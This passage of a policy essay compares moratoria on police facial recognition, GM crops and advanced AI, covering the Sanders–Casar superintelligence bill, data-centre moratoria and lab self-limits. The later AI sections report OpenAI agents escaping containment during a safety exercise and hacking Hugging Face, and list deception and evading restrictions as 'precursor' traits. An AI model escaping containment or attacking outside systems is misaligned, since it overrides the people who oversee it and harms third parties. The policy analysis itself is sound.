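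### Whether police solved fewer crimes

Most offenders probably do not know what software their local detectives use, so a ban might affect the share of crimes that police solve (the clearance rate) without affecting the number of crimes. Kim and Joo (2025), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement*, found that clearance rates fell after full bans, and by similar amounts across races and genders. This is the best evidence that bans have a harmful effect. The fall was statistically significant, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but a significant fall can still be small.

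Detroit police made 115 facial recognition requests in 2020, and 60% produced a possible match, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. That makes about 69 possible matches in a city that records more than 10,000 violent crimes a year. Even if every match had solved a crime that police could not have solved otherwise, losing them would have lowered the clearance rate for violent crime by less than one percentage point. A much larger fall after a ban would need another explanation, unless police in the ban cities had used the technology far more than Detroit's did. Other explanations are plausible, since many large departments lost officers after 2020 and the share of murders solved fell nationally.

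Kim and Joo think the similar effect across groups challenges the assumption that the technology is biased. But clearance rates are a poor test of bias, because police generally count a crime as cleared once they have arrested and charged someone, even if a court later finds they had the wrong person. If the technology led police to arrest more innocent people, the clearance rate could go up.

### Studies of cities that adopted it

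A larger body of data comes from cities that started using facial recognition. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) covers 268 cities between 1997 and 2020, and compares changes in cities that had adopted the technology with changes in those that had not. Felony violence and homicide fell after adoption, and fell most in cities that adopted early. Racial disparities in arrests for violent crime did not grow.

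With 268 cities, this study has far more statistical power than one with eight bans. But cities choose when to adopt, and a department that buys facial recognition often buys cameras and hires analysts around the same time, which could also reduce violence. The larger benefit for early adopters is also odd, because the software of the early 2000s made far more mistakes than today's. The study's explanation, that benefits grow with time, is possible, but early adopters may instead have been better-funded departments.

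Gao's undergraduate thesis, *A Quantitative Analysis on Impact of Facial Recognition Technology on Chicago Crime* (2021), found a much narrower benefit. It compared Chicago, which adopted the technology in 2013, with Milwaukee, which had not. Car theft fell in Chicago relative to Milwaukee, but Gao found no link between the technology and homicide, robbery, assault or the other crimes examined. If facial recognition deters car thieves, bans should lead to more car theft, yet Taliaferro's main estimate for Massachusetts is a slight fall.

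The studies also disagree about race. Johnson, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests*, examined 1,136 cities and found that police use of the technology contributed to greater racial disparity in arrests. Both results could be correct, because the 268-city study measured disparities only for violent offences, and officers have more discretion over whom to arrest for minor ones.

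Detroit's police have no data on how often a search led to an arrest or a conviction. Kinsey of the Policing Project, a police accountability group, argued in a written statement to the US Commission on Civil Rights that nobody can evaluate the public safety benefits without more openness from police and tests under real conditions. With better records, a department could compare cases in which its detectives ran a search with similar cases in which they did not. That comparison would be much more informative about the value of a search than a citywide crime rate is.

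### Wrongful arrests

In January 2025, Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) reported eight confirmed wrongful arrests after false matches, seven of them of Black people. By spring 2026, the ACLU knew of 14. The fourteenth person arrested was Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma, who spent six months in jail because of a facial recognition search by Maryland police, according to the ACLU. Part of the rise comes from old cases becoming public. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Richard Dillon in 2023 for a crime committed more than 300 miles from where he was, but he did not sue until June 2026, as CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reported.

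Police in New Jersey, Detroit, St. Louis and Maryland made the earliest arrests listed in the ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, and none of them were under a ban. The numbers are too small to credit the bans for this. The 21 cities with bans had about 5.7 million residents at the 2020 census, or 1.7% of the US population. If bans made no difference and the 14 known cases were distributed by population, we would expect 0.24 cases in those cities. Even if their police would have run searches at four times the national rate without the bans, we would expect only about one case.

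A facial recognition ban that officers obey prevents arrests based on false matches from their own searches, but what they do instead is an open question. Bambauer's *Facial Recognition as a Less Bad Option* argues that critics of the technology rarely ask "compared to what?" Eyewitnesses also make mistakes, and Bambauer considers the software much more accurate than they are. On this view, a ban could increase total wrongful arrests by making police rely more on witnesses.

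That argument assumes that the software replaces the witness. In Robert Williams's case, Detroit police used both. The software suggested Williams, the police put his photo in a line-up, and a security contractor who had not seen the theft picked him out. A search of millions of photos tends to find the innocent people who look most like the suspect, and a witness is more likely to choose one of them than an ordinary stand-in, so the witness can repeat the software's mistake. Bambauer is right that the comparison matters, but it should be between investigations with and without a search, and nobody has measured that.

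Detroit already had a rule in 2019 that a face recognition match was only a lead. Police in Florence, Kentucky, also had this rule, but a detective there allegedly relied on a match alone to arrest Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024. On 6 November 2026 a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed, holding that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also denied the detective immunity at this stage.

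A stricter rule seems to have worked better in Detroit. Under the 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, the police need independent evidence against a suspect before they can hold a line-up based on a facial-recognition match. Detroit never passed a ban, but searches fell by 91% in two years, from about 100 in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, only one of which produced a lead. The police credit the new policy, but they must have been cutting back before it took effect in August 2024. At the 2023 rate, they would have run nearly 60 searches by then, more than twice the total for all of 2024. Lawsuits and bad publicity probably played a part.

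Taliaferro tries to weigh wrongful arrests against crime by comparing the extra property damage after a ban with the $300,000 that Detroit paid Williams. At the FBI's figure of $2,661 for the average loss in a burglary, 4.2 extra incidents a month per 100,000 residents would cost about $135,000 a year. For a population of that size, one such payment would cancel a little over two years of savings from not having a ban. Detroit has more than 600,000 residents, so its savings, if real, would exceed the payment within five months. The calculation also leaves out the harm of 30 hours in a cell and the loss of privacy for everyone in the database.

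### What delay cost Australian canola growers

For GM crops, the most detailed estimate of what a halt cost farmers comes from Australia. The national regulator approved GM canola, a type of oilseed rape, in 2003, but the main growing states did not allow farmers to grow it until 2008 or 2010. *The economic and environmental cost of delayed GM crop adoption* (Biden, Smyth and Hudson, 2018) estimated that canola farmers lost A$485.6 million between 2004 and 2014 and grew 1.1 million tonnes less than they could have. It also estimated that they applied an extra 6.5 million kilograms of active pesticide ingredients and burned an extra 8.7 million litres of diesel. Extra greenhouse gas emissions were about 24,000 tonnes over the decade, roughly what 5,000 cars emit in one year.

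The three researchers estimated how much GM canola Australians would have planted from the rate at which Canadian farmers adopted it. Canadians switched very quickly, but Australians were slower once they had the chance, and by the middle of the 2010s GM varieties covered only about a fifth of their canola. Many already grew conventionally bred canola that tolerated other weedkillers, so the GM seed offered them less. If the modelled adoption was faster than Australian farmers would have chosen, the loss was smaller than A$485.6 million.

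The economic review that South Australia commissioned before ending its moratorium estimated that the policy cost the state's canola growers up to A$33 million between 2004 and 2018. South Australia grows much less canola than Western Australia or New South Wales, so the two figures do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that the cost was real but moderate.

### Emissions and yields in Europe

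*Genetically modified crops support climate change mitigation* (Kovak, Blaustein-Rejto and Qaim, 2022) estimates that growing GM crops widely in Europe would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 33 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, or 7.5% of the EU's agricultural emissions in 2017. The paper argues that most of the reduction would come from outside Europe, because higher European yields would let farmers elsewhere clear less forest and grassland to meet the same demand.

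The estimate assumes that European farmers would adopt the crops about as widely as American farmers have, that yields would rise, and that higher yields would spare land elsewhere. The second assumption is the most disputed. Klümper and Qaim (2014) reviewed 147 studies and found that GM crops had raised yields by 22% on average, with larger gains in developing countries. Farmers in rich countries already control most weeds and insects by other means, so GM varieties prevent less damage there. The US National Academies, in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), found no sign in national data that GM varieties had made American maize, soybean or cotton yields grow faster. Heinemann and colleagues (2014) compared maize in the American Midwest with maize in western Europe, where farmers grew almost no GM varieties, and found that European yields had kept pace.

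National averages also reflect weather, soil and ordinary breeding, so these results are compatible with a modest yield gain, but they make a large gain in Europe less likely. The estimate of 33 million tonnes compares today's Europe with one in which farmers plant GM crops freely. Shoppers' refusal and the national opt-outs would have prevented that even if the EU had never stopped approving crops, so even if the estimate is right, it does not measure the effect of the 1998–2004 halt.

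### What safety reviews found

The halt gave researchers an accidental comparison group. Americans and Canadians ate food from GM crops for two decades while western Europeans ate very little. The National Academies compared trends in cancer, obesity, diabetes, kidney disease, coeliac disease, food allergies and autism in the two regions, and found no pattern that GM food would explain. This comparison could miss a small or very slow effect, but would probably have shown a large one. The Academies also reviewed animal feeding studies and chemical analyses, and found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones.

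The European Commission similarly concluded in *A Decade of EU-Funded GMO Research* (2010) that GM organisms are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred plants. The report summarised 130 projects involving more than 500 research groups over 25 years. Hilbeck and colleagues (2015) objected in *No scientific consensus on GMO safety*, a statement signed by about 300 researchers. They argued that too few studies had followed people or animals for long enough, and that regulators should judge each crop separately. The National Academies also wanted regulators to assess individual products. The disagreement is mainly over how much reassurance the existing evidence gives about the crops already on the market, and the large reviews are more convincing on that point. The halt therefore probably did not prevent any harm to Europeans' health from the varieties then awaiting approval, though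 ministers could not have known this in 1998.

### What Europe may have gained

Opponents of GM crops make a better case on the environment. In Britain, seed companies agreed not to sell GM crops until the government had finished a large field experiment. Researchers split about 200 fields between GM and conventional varieties of beet, maize and spring oilseed rape, and published the results in 2003. The GM beet and rape fields had fewer weeds and weed seeds, and fewer of the bees and butterflies that depend on them, while the GM maize fields had more. The differences came from the weedkillers farmers used with each crop, not the added genes.

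The British government acted on these results in March 2004, when it opposed growing the beet and rape and accepted the maize in principle. Bayer withdrew the maize within weeks because of the conditions attached. Ministers had wanted to know how the crops would affect farmland wildlife, and the experiment tested that. Few moratoria have led so directly from a question to an experiment and then to a decision.

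The findings do not apply to every GM crop. The National Academies found that fields of insect-resistant crops tended to have more insect diversity than fields sprayed with insecticide. They also found that weeds resistant to the weedkiller glyphosate had become a major problem where farmers relied heavily on GM crops that tolerate the chemical. European farmers have had less of this problem but have had to use other weedkillers.

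Evidence from the American seed market supports some of the opponents' fears. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Concentration and Competition in U.S. Agribusiness* (2023), two companies, Bayer and Corteva, sold more than half of the maize, soybean and cotton seed that American farmers bought between 2018 and 2020. Between 1990 and 2020, seed prices rose by 463% for crops that are mostly GM, compared with 270% for all crops. Farmers may have got better seed for the money, and mergers affected Europe too, so these figures do not measure how much the halt saved European farmers.

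Consumer choice is the hardest gain to assess. Europeans can avoid GM ingredients by reading labels, but few shops sell GM food, so shoppers who would accept it for a lower price have little choice. The EU's GM labelling rules do not cover meat and milk, but Germany has a voluntary "Ohne Gentechnik" ("without genetic engineering") label for them, which many dairies now use.

### Did the halts produce lasting rules?

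A moratorium may not have caused the law that followed it. Better evidence that it did would be a statement by the people who imposed the moratorium that they would end it in exchange for the law, or a law that explicitly replaces the moratorium.

There is evidence of the first kind for the European rules on labelling and tracing, because the five governments that declared the suspension had made those rules their condition for ending it. The EU had already required labels on some GM foods in 1997 and 1998, so it would probably have extended labelling eventually even without the suspension. But tracing ingredients from farm to shop was expensive and exporters opposed it, and the blocked approvals gave the Commission a strong reason to propose it anyway. The rules have outlasted the suspension by 22 years, although many gene-edited plants will be exempt from 2028.

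Virginia's 2022 law has the second kind, because it replaced the state's ban. The ban could end only through a new statute, so anyone who wanted the technology back had to write rules for it. "From Ban to Approval", a study of the law's history, said the law failed to "properly account for the harms" of police use, according to Biometric Update's *Studies show US police facial recognition use is advancing*. State Senator Scott Surovell had promised that Virginia would analyse the technology's effectiveness and any discriminatory effects before re-examining the law in 2025, Governing reported. Police then used the technology so little that there was almost nothing to analyse.

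Elsewhere in the United States the link is weaker. BridgeDetroit counts at least 15 states that restrict or regulate police facial recognition, while Loyola University Chicago's *Evolving Technology in Law Enforcement* counted 23 with restrictions by August 2025. The two probably define restrictions differently. *The Face of Criminality* (Jones, 2026) explains that some of these laws require probable cause for a search and others limit searches to serious crimes.

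City bans on facial recognition were neither necessary for a state law nor enough to produce one. Washington State regulated police use in March 2020, with Microsoft's support, before any of its cities or counties had banned it. California has five city bans, but its legislature has rejected both a new ban and a set of rules. City bans may have helped in Massachusetts, where six municipalities acted before the state did and the ACLU campaigned at both levels. But the state's limits were part of a police reform bill that followed George Floyd's murder, so legislators might have passed something similar anyway. Maine also passed a strict law in 2021, a year after Portland's ban.

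Some of the firmest limits on the technology came from lawsuits by people whom the police had wrongly arrested. Williams's settlement changed Detroit's rules, and Osorio's case may change other departments' rules if higher courts agree with the judge. Both men could sue only because their police forces were using the technology. A ban may slow this kind of rule-making because it leaves fewer local cases for courts to decide.

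The EU's AI Act restricts live facial recognition in public places more tightly than most American laws do. Police may use it only to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. These limits came after the American bans, and European officials certainly knew of them. In January 2020, eight months after San Francisco's vote, a leaked Commission draft included the option of a three-to-five-year ban on facial recognition in public places. The Commission dropped the idea the following month.

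Europe also had its own reasons for restricting biometric surveillance. A 2016 EU law already let police process biometric data only where strictly necessary, and a European campaign called Reclaim Your Face demanded a ban on mass biometric surveillance. The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a complete ban on live use, then accepted the exceptions because national governments insisted on them. The American bans may have made a prohibition seem more realistic to European campaigners, but the main evidence for this is that the American bans came first.

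## AI pauses now proposed or in force

The pauses that would stop companies from building more capable AI are still bills or proposals. The pauses in force are local and much narrower. Some counties and cities have stopped issuing permits for new data centres, and two large school districts have restricted students' use of chatbots and similar tools.

| Measure | What it stops | Whom it binds | What ends it | Status |
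|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | AI labs, if they agree | Six months or more | Not adopted |
| Data-centre bill | Building or upgrading AI data centres | Developers in the US | A federal AI safety law | Introduced March 2026 |
| Superintelligence bill: pause | Work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations | AI developers in the US | A new federal department has staff and rules | Introduced September 2026 |
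| Superintelligence bill: ban | Superintelligence, and systems with a "precursor" trait | Anyone in the US | No end date | Introduced September 2026 |
| Altman and Brockman's plan | Systems above an agreed level of ability | Labs that agree | Proof of adequate safeguards | Proposed November 2026 |
| Local data-centre moratoria | Permits for new data centres | Developers in one area | Usually a set date | In force in some places |

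### The six-month letter

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter signed by over a thousand people, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. They asked AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of more powerful systems, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. If the labs refused, they wanted governments to "step in and institute a moratorium".

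No major lab paused, and Musk founded a competitor, xAI, the same year. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was not yet training GPT-5, but it kept improving GPT-4 and released a faster version in November. Italy's data protection authority made OpenAI withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks that spring over privacy concerns, but the order did not affect training elsewhere.

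Most later proposals replaced the six months with a condition. In October 2025 another statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it safely and the public strongly supports it. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also supported an attempt to slow down, provided that other countries did the same.

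### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who wrote Austin's facial recognition ban, announced a much stronger measure on 3 September 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sanders cited the attack in the announcement, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

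The bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause. It defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system with the ability to destroy humanity or strip it of power, including the ability to plan how. The second compares AI with people, and its wording seems to have changed during September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the text they introduced three weeks later covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Under that wording, a system that only equalled people would fall outside the second definition.

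The pause applies to systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed would take about a month to do that many. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice as many to train GPT-4, so the bill's threshold is close to the 2023 letter's. Epoch had counted more than 30 models above the bill's threshold by mid-2025, so the pause would affect many developers besides the few leading ones.

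The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. If officials were slow, the pause would continue, as New York State's halt on facial recognition in schools did. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

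### The "precursor" traits

The ban also covers systems well short of superintelligence. The bill lists six "precursor" characteristics that "could lead to" it, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one. They include the ability to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development;
- get round restrictions to hack into computers;
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
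- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in a libertarian magazine, argues that the ban would outlaw the models that leading labs are developing today. Its best evidence is a press release in which the bill's sponsors said that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The article also objects that the criminal penalties, of up to 20 years in prison, apply to reckless as well as intentional violations.

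If the sponsors' description of today's models is right, the ban matters more than the pause. Even after the new department hired its staff, wrote its rules and ended the pause, the leading models would still be illegal because they have a precursor trait. Because the bill uses the word "possess", a company could not lawfully keep such a model even if it stopped using it. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Smaller and more specialised systems could continue, but Congress would have to narrow the list of traits before the most capable general models could return.

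### Support, opposition and narrower bills

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Some people who want stronger AI rules did not endorse it. The AI critic Gary Marcus, who has called for a federal AI agency since 2023, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. The bill directs the new department to seek international agreements, with help from the State Department, but the American pause would not depend on them.

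President Trump opposes the approach. The week the sponsors released the text, he told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats won both houses in November, which improves the chances of a hearing, but Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce the bill in January. It would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to become law.

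In an interview released on 11 November, Casar also proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract Republicans. He described it as a halt until people have better control of the situation, which makes it closer to a moratorium than a ban. Ro Khanna, a Democratic representative from California, had already announced a broader AI bill with a similar temporary ban, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026).

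A law like this needs a definition of self-improvement, but the Sanders–Casar bill uses the term once without defining it. AI already does part of the work of building its successors, so legislators would have to decide how much of that work to allow. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that shows how hard this would be. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research. A court might have to decide whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

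*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in Britain would also ban superintelligence.

### Limits that companies set themselves

In a safety policy adopted in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards ready. It dropped this unilateral pause commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that such a promise made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay only if its leaders think that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

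The promise, like Amazon's halt on selling facial recognition to the police, lasted only as long as the company wanted. Sanders and Casar cited such promises to argue for legislation. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), quotes earlier pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause development. Casar said that leaving companies to act on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

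On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a joint limit instead. According to The Next Web, labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability and could go further only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The limit would rise over time, so the plan is a series of conditional pauses with no fixed length.

The labs would need a common measure of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability, *p*, to each word that actually comes next. Perplexity is then:

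**exp(average of −ln *p*)**

A model that gave every correct word a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on ability would be a minimum perplexity that labs agreed to stay at or above.

Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to collaborate, but criticised the measure. He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for completing tasks. This can make the model a much better programmer without making it better at predicting text, so a lab could stay within the limit while its models became more capable.

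A measure other than perplexity might avoid these objections. The Sanders–Casar bill counts training operations, which would include those spent on reinforcement learning. But developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same number of operations, so a fixed threshold would allow stronger models every year.

### The antitrust suit

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. The subscribers allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement when they publicly supported slowing AI development.

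American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers have to show that the companies agreed, not just that their leaders said similar things. The law also allows competitors to lobby the government together, even for legislation that would limit competition among them. The suit looks weak if public statements are the main evidence.

An actual pact would be easier to challenge in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept public safety as a reason to restrict competition. Altman and Brockman's plan asks rival companies to agree on limits to their products, so it is closer to the engineers' agreement than anything the subscribers complained about in September.

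Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered questions from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A pause imposed by Congress would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute have not made an agreement with each other.

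### Moratoria on data centres

Before turning to superintelligence, Sanders tried to slow AI by stopping the construction of data centres. On 25 March he introduced the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which he announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The moratorium would also cover upgrades to existing AI data centres, and would last until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI's dangers.

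The conditions for ending this moratorium go well beyond AI safety, so a law that dealt only with dangerous models would apparently not end it. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), new data centres must not raise consumers' electricity bills or harm the environment. Local people must have the power to reject them, builders must use union labour, and taxpayers must not subsidise them.

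The bill would limit the growth of computing power without directly stopping any AI system, because companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have. To make it harder for companies to build the same data centres abroad, the bill would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that lack comparable protections.

Local moratoria on data centers are usually about land, power and water. A county or city stops issuing permits, often for six months to a year, while officials write zoning rules for data centers, which their existing code doesn't mention. Residents complain about strain on the electricity grid, water used for cooling, and noise from fans and backup generators. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a large project near the wells that supply the city's drinking water. Legislators in New York,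 Georgia and other states proposed statewide moratoria early in 2026. Opposition also crosses party lines. Axios reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, both oppose the building boom.

The clearest evidence that moratoria push projects elsewhere comes from Singapore, which is short of land and power and stopped approving new data centres in 2019. Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which soon became one of the fastest-growing data-centre markets in the region. Singapore began accepting applications again in 2022, with a cap on capacity and strict standards for energy efficiency. Some of Johor's growth would have happened without the pause because land and electricity are cheaper there.

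An American developer can move even more easily, since the next county may have the same power lines and no moratorium. Moving is harder when electricity is short. Ireland had a de facto moratorium around Dublin in the early 2020s, when the grid operator stopped offering connections to new data centres there. By 2023 data centres were using about a fifth of the country's electricity, which left few places nearby with power to spare.

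### School restrictions

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, restricted students' use of generative AI, such as chatbots, in September 2026. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools but not high schools. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of every age, according to Education Week.

Like the city bans on facial recognition, these rules restrict use, and they bind people the district already supervises. A district can block a chatbot on its own computers and network, but it has little control over what a student does on a phone at home.

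### The opposite kind of "AI moratorium"

In American politics, "AI moratorium" has also meant a halt to regulating AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters said companies could not follow 50 sets of rules. The Senate removed the provision that July by 99 votes to 1, on an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. An attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

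The House text covered state and local laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems sold across state lines. Facial recognition software is an AI system, so companies might have used the provision to challenge city bans on it. Cities could have answered that they were only deciding what their own police may buy.

Trump then tried to reach the same goal without Congress. In an executive order of December 2025, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so each law stays in force unless a court blocks it, Congress overrides it or the state repeals it.

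The effort in Congress has shifted towards federal rules that could replace state ones. Sen. Blackburn now has a bill, the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, whose full title includes the aim of eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos". According to her office's summary, the bill begins with a duty on AI developers to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and it requires quarterly reports on jobs lost to AI. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which opens with rules for the most advanced AI. From January a bill that overrides state laws will need Democratic support to pass either house, and Democrats are likely to ask for strong federal rules in return.

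## Which lessons carry over to an AI pause

No country has halted development of advanced AI, so predictions about a pause have to be based on other technologies. Campaigners can learn something from how the GM and facial recognition coalitions won, and legislators can learn from how those halts ended and where the halted activity moved. But AI differs from both technologies in ways that weaken several of these lessons.

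### Trigger events and allies in office

Supporters of an AI pause were already studying the European campaign against GM crops in 2023, when groups such as PauseAI held their first protests. They found some encouraging facts. Europe's protests had been small, and the events that changed opinion did not have to be disasters or even involve GM crops. Americans were also worried about AI, and in a YouGov poll that April, 69% supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development.

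But AI had not yet had a trigger event, and the campaigners had no allies in government like Europe's Green ministers. Politicians who took the danger seriously often wanted their own country to build the technology first. Boycotts also looked unpromising, because AI companies were spending far more than they earned and would not give in as quickly as a supermarket. On this argument, the lack of allies in office was the main obstacle, and a pause was unlikely in the short run. The poll supports that conclusion, since a majority favoured a pause in 2023 but no government imposed one.

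In September 2026, majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too quickly, as did 64% of American adults overall, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share concerned about a threat to human survival at 73%. Fewer people want a complete halt. Americans want to slow development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to call the risks very serious (53% compared with 29%), according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

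The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest thing AI has had to a trigger event. AI agents carried out the attack themselves, whereas mad cow disease had nothing to do with genetic engineering. OpenAI said it expected such attacks "to become more commonplace" (Rowe, 2026, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*) and later called this one a "warning shot" (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI*). Sanders and Casar cited the break-in when they announced their bill about six weeks later. All the 2026 polls above came after the break-in, so we cannot tell from them how much it changed opinion.

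Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, thinks the alarm was overblown. In Higgins's account, OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents, which followed a logical path to an outside server, and commentators then repeated the industry's story about how powerful its products are. Even if Higgins is right, the event could still act as a trigger, because a company that fails to restrict its agents loses trust, as food regulators did over mad cow disease. But on this reading, the break-in is at least as good a reason for stricter containment rules as for a pause.

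### What the November elections changed

AI campaigners have more allies in office since the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) still predicts that Congress will pass a strong law early next year, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes more of the results to anger over data centres. In one poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) points out that more people named other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

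Local results were clearer. *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026) reports that voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The industry's main campaign network also lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Political committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million, $44.4 million of it from groups that favour regulation. Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing, because most of the candidates these groups opposed were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans.

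Some of that money came from Anthropic, whose own work a pause would halt. The company gave $40 million to the non-profit behind one of the pro-regulation networks. Monsanto, by contrast, never paid for the campaign against GM crops. Anthropic's support helps candidates who want safety rules, but it gives campaigners little reason to expect the company's help in winning a pause.

The biggest difference from the GM case is that political inaction kept new GM crops off the market, but it lets AI training continue. A company needed the EU's approval to sell a GM crop, so ministers with 30 of 87 votes could stop approvals by withholding their votes. An American company needs no approval to train an AI model. To stop it, opponents have to get a bill through both houses of Congress and past the president, so a minority that blocks the bill helps the companies.

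An approval law like the one Hashim expects would change that. If companies needed permission to release their most powerful models, officials could create a de facto moratorium by leaving applications undecided, even if Congress had not intended one. Campaigners who cannot win a pause might get further by supporting a licensing law, as Europe's Greens did in the 1980s. Companies can learn from the same history and will probably ask for deadlines on officials' decisions.

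### Different groups want different things

An AI pause should be much harder to win than a moratorium on GM food, because more than a billion people use AI, whereas GM food offered shoppers almost nothing they would miss. But a pause on training more powerful models, which the 2023 letter called for, would leave the current ones on sale, so users would lose only improvements they had not yet seen. The Sanders–Casar ban would still face the difficulty, because it could outlaw models that people already use.

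Disagreement among AI's critics is a harder problem for campaigners:

| Group | Main worry | What might satisfy it without a pause |
|---|---|---|
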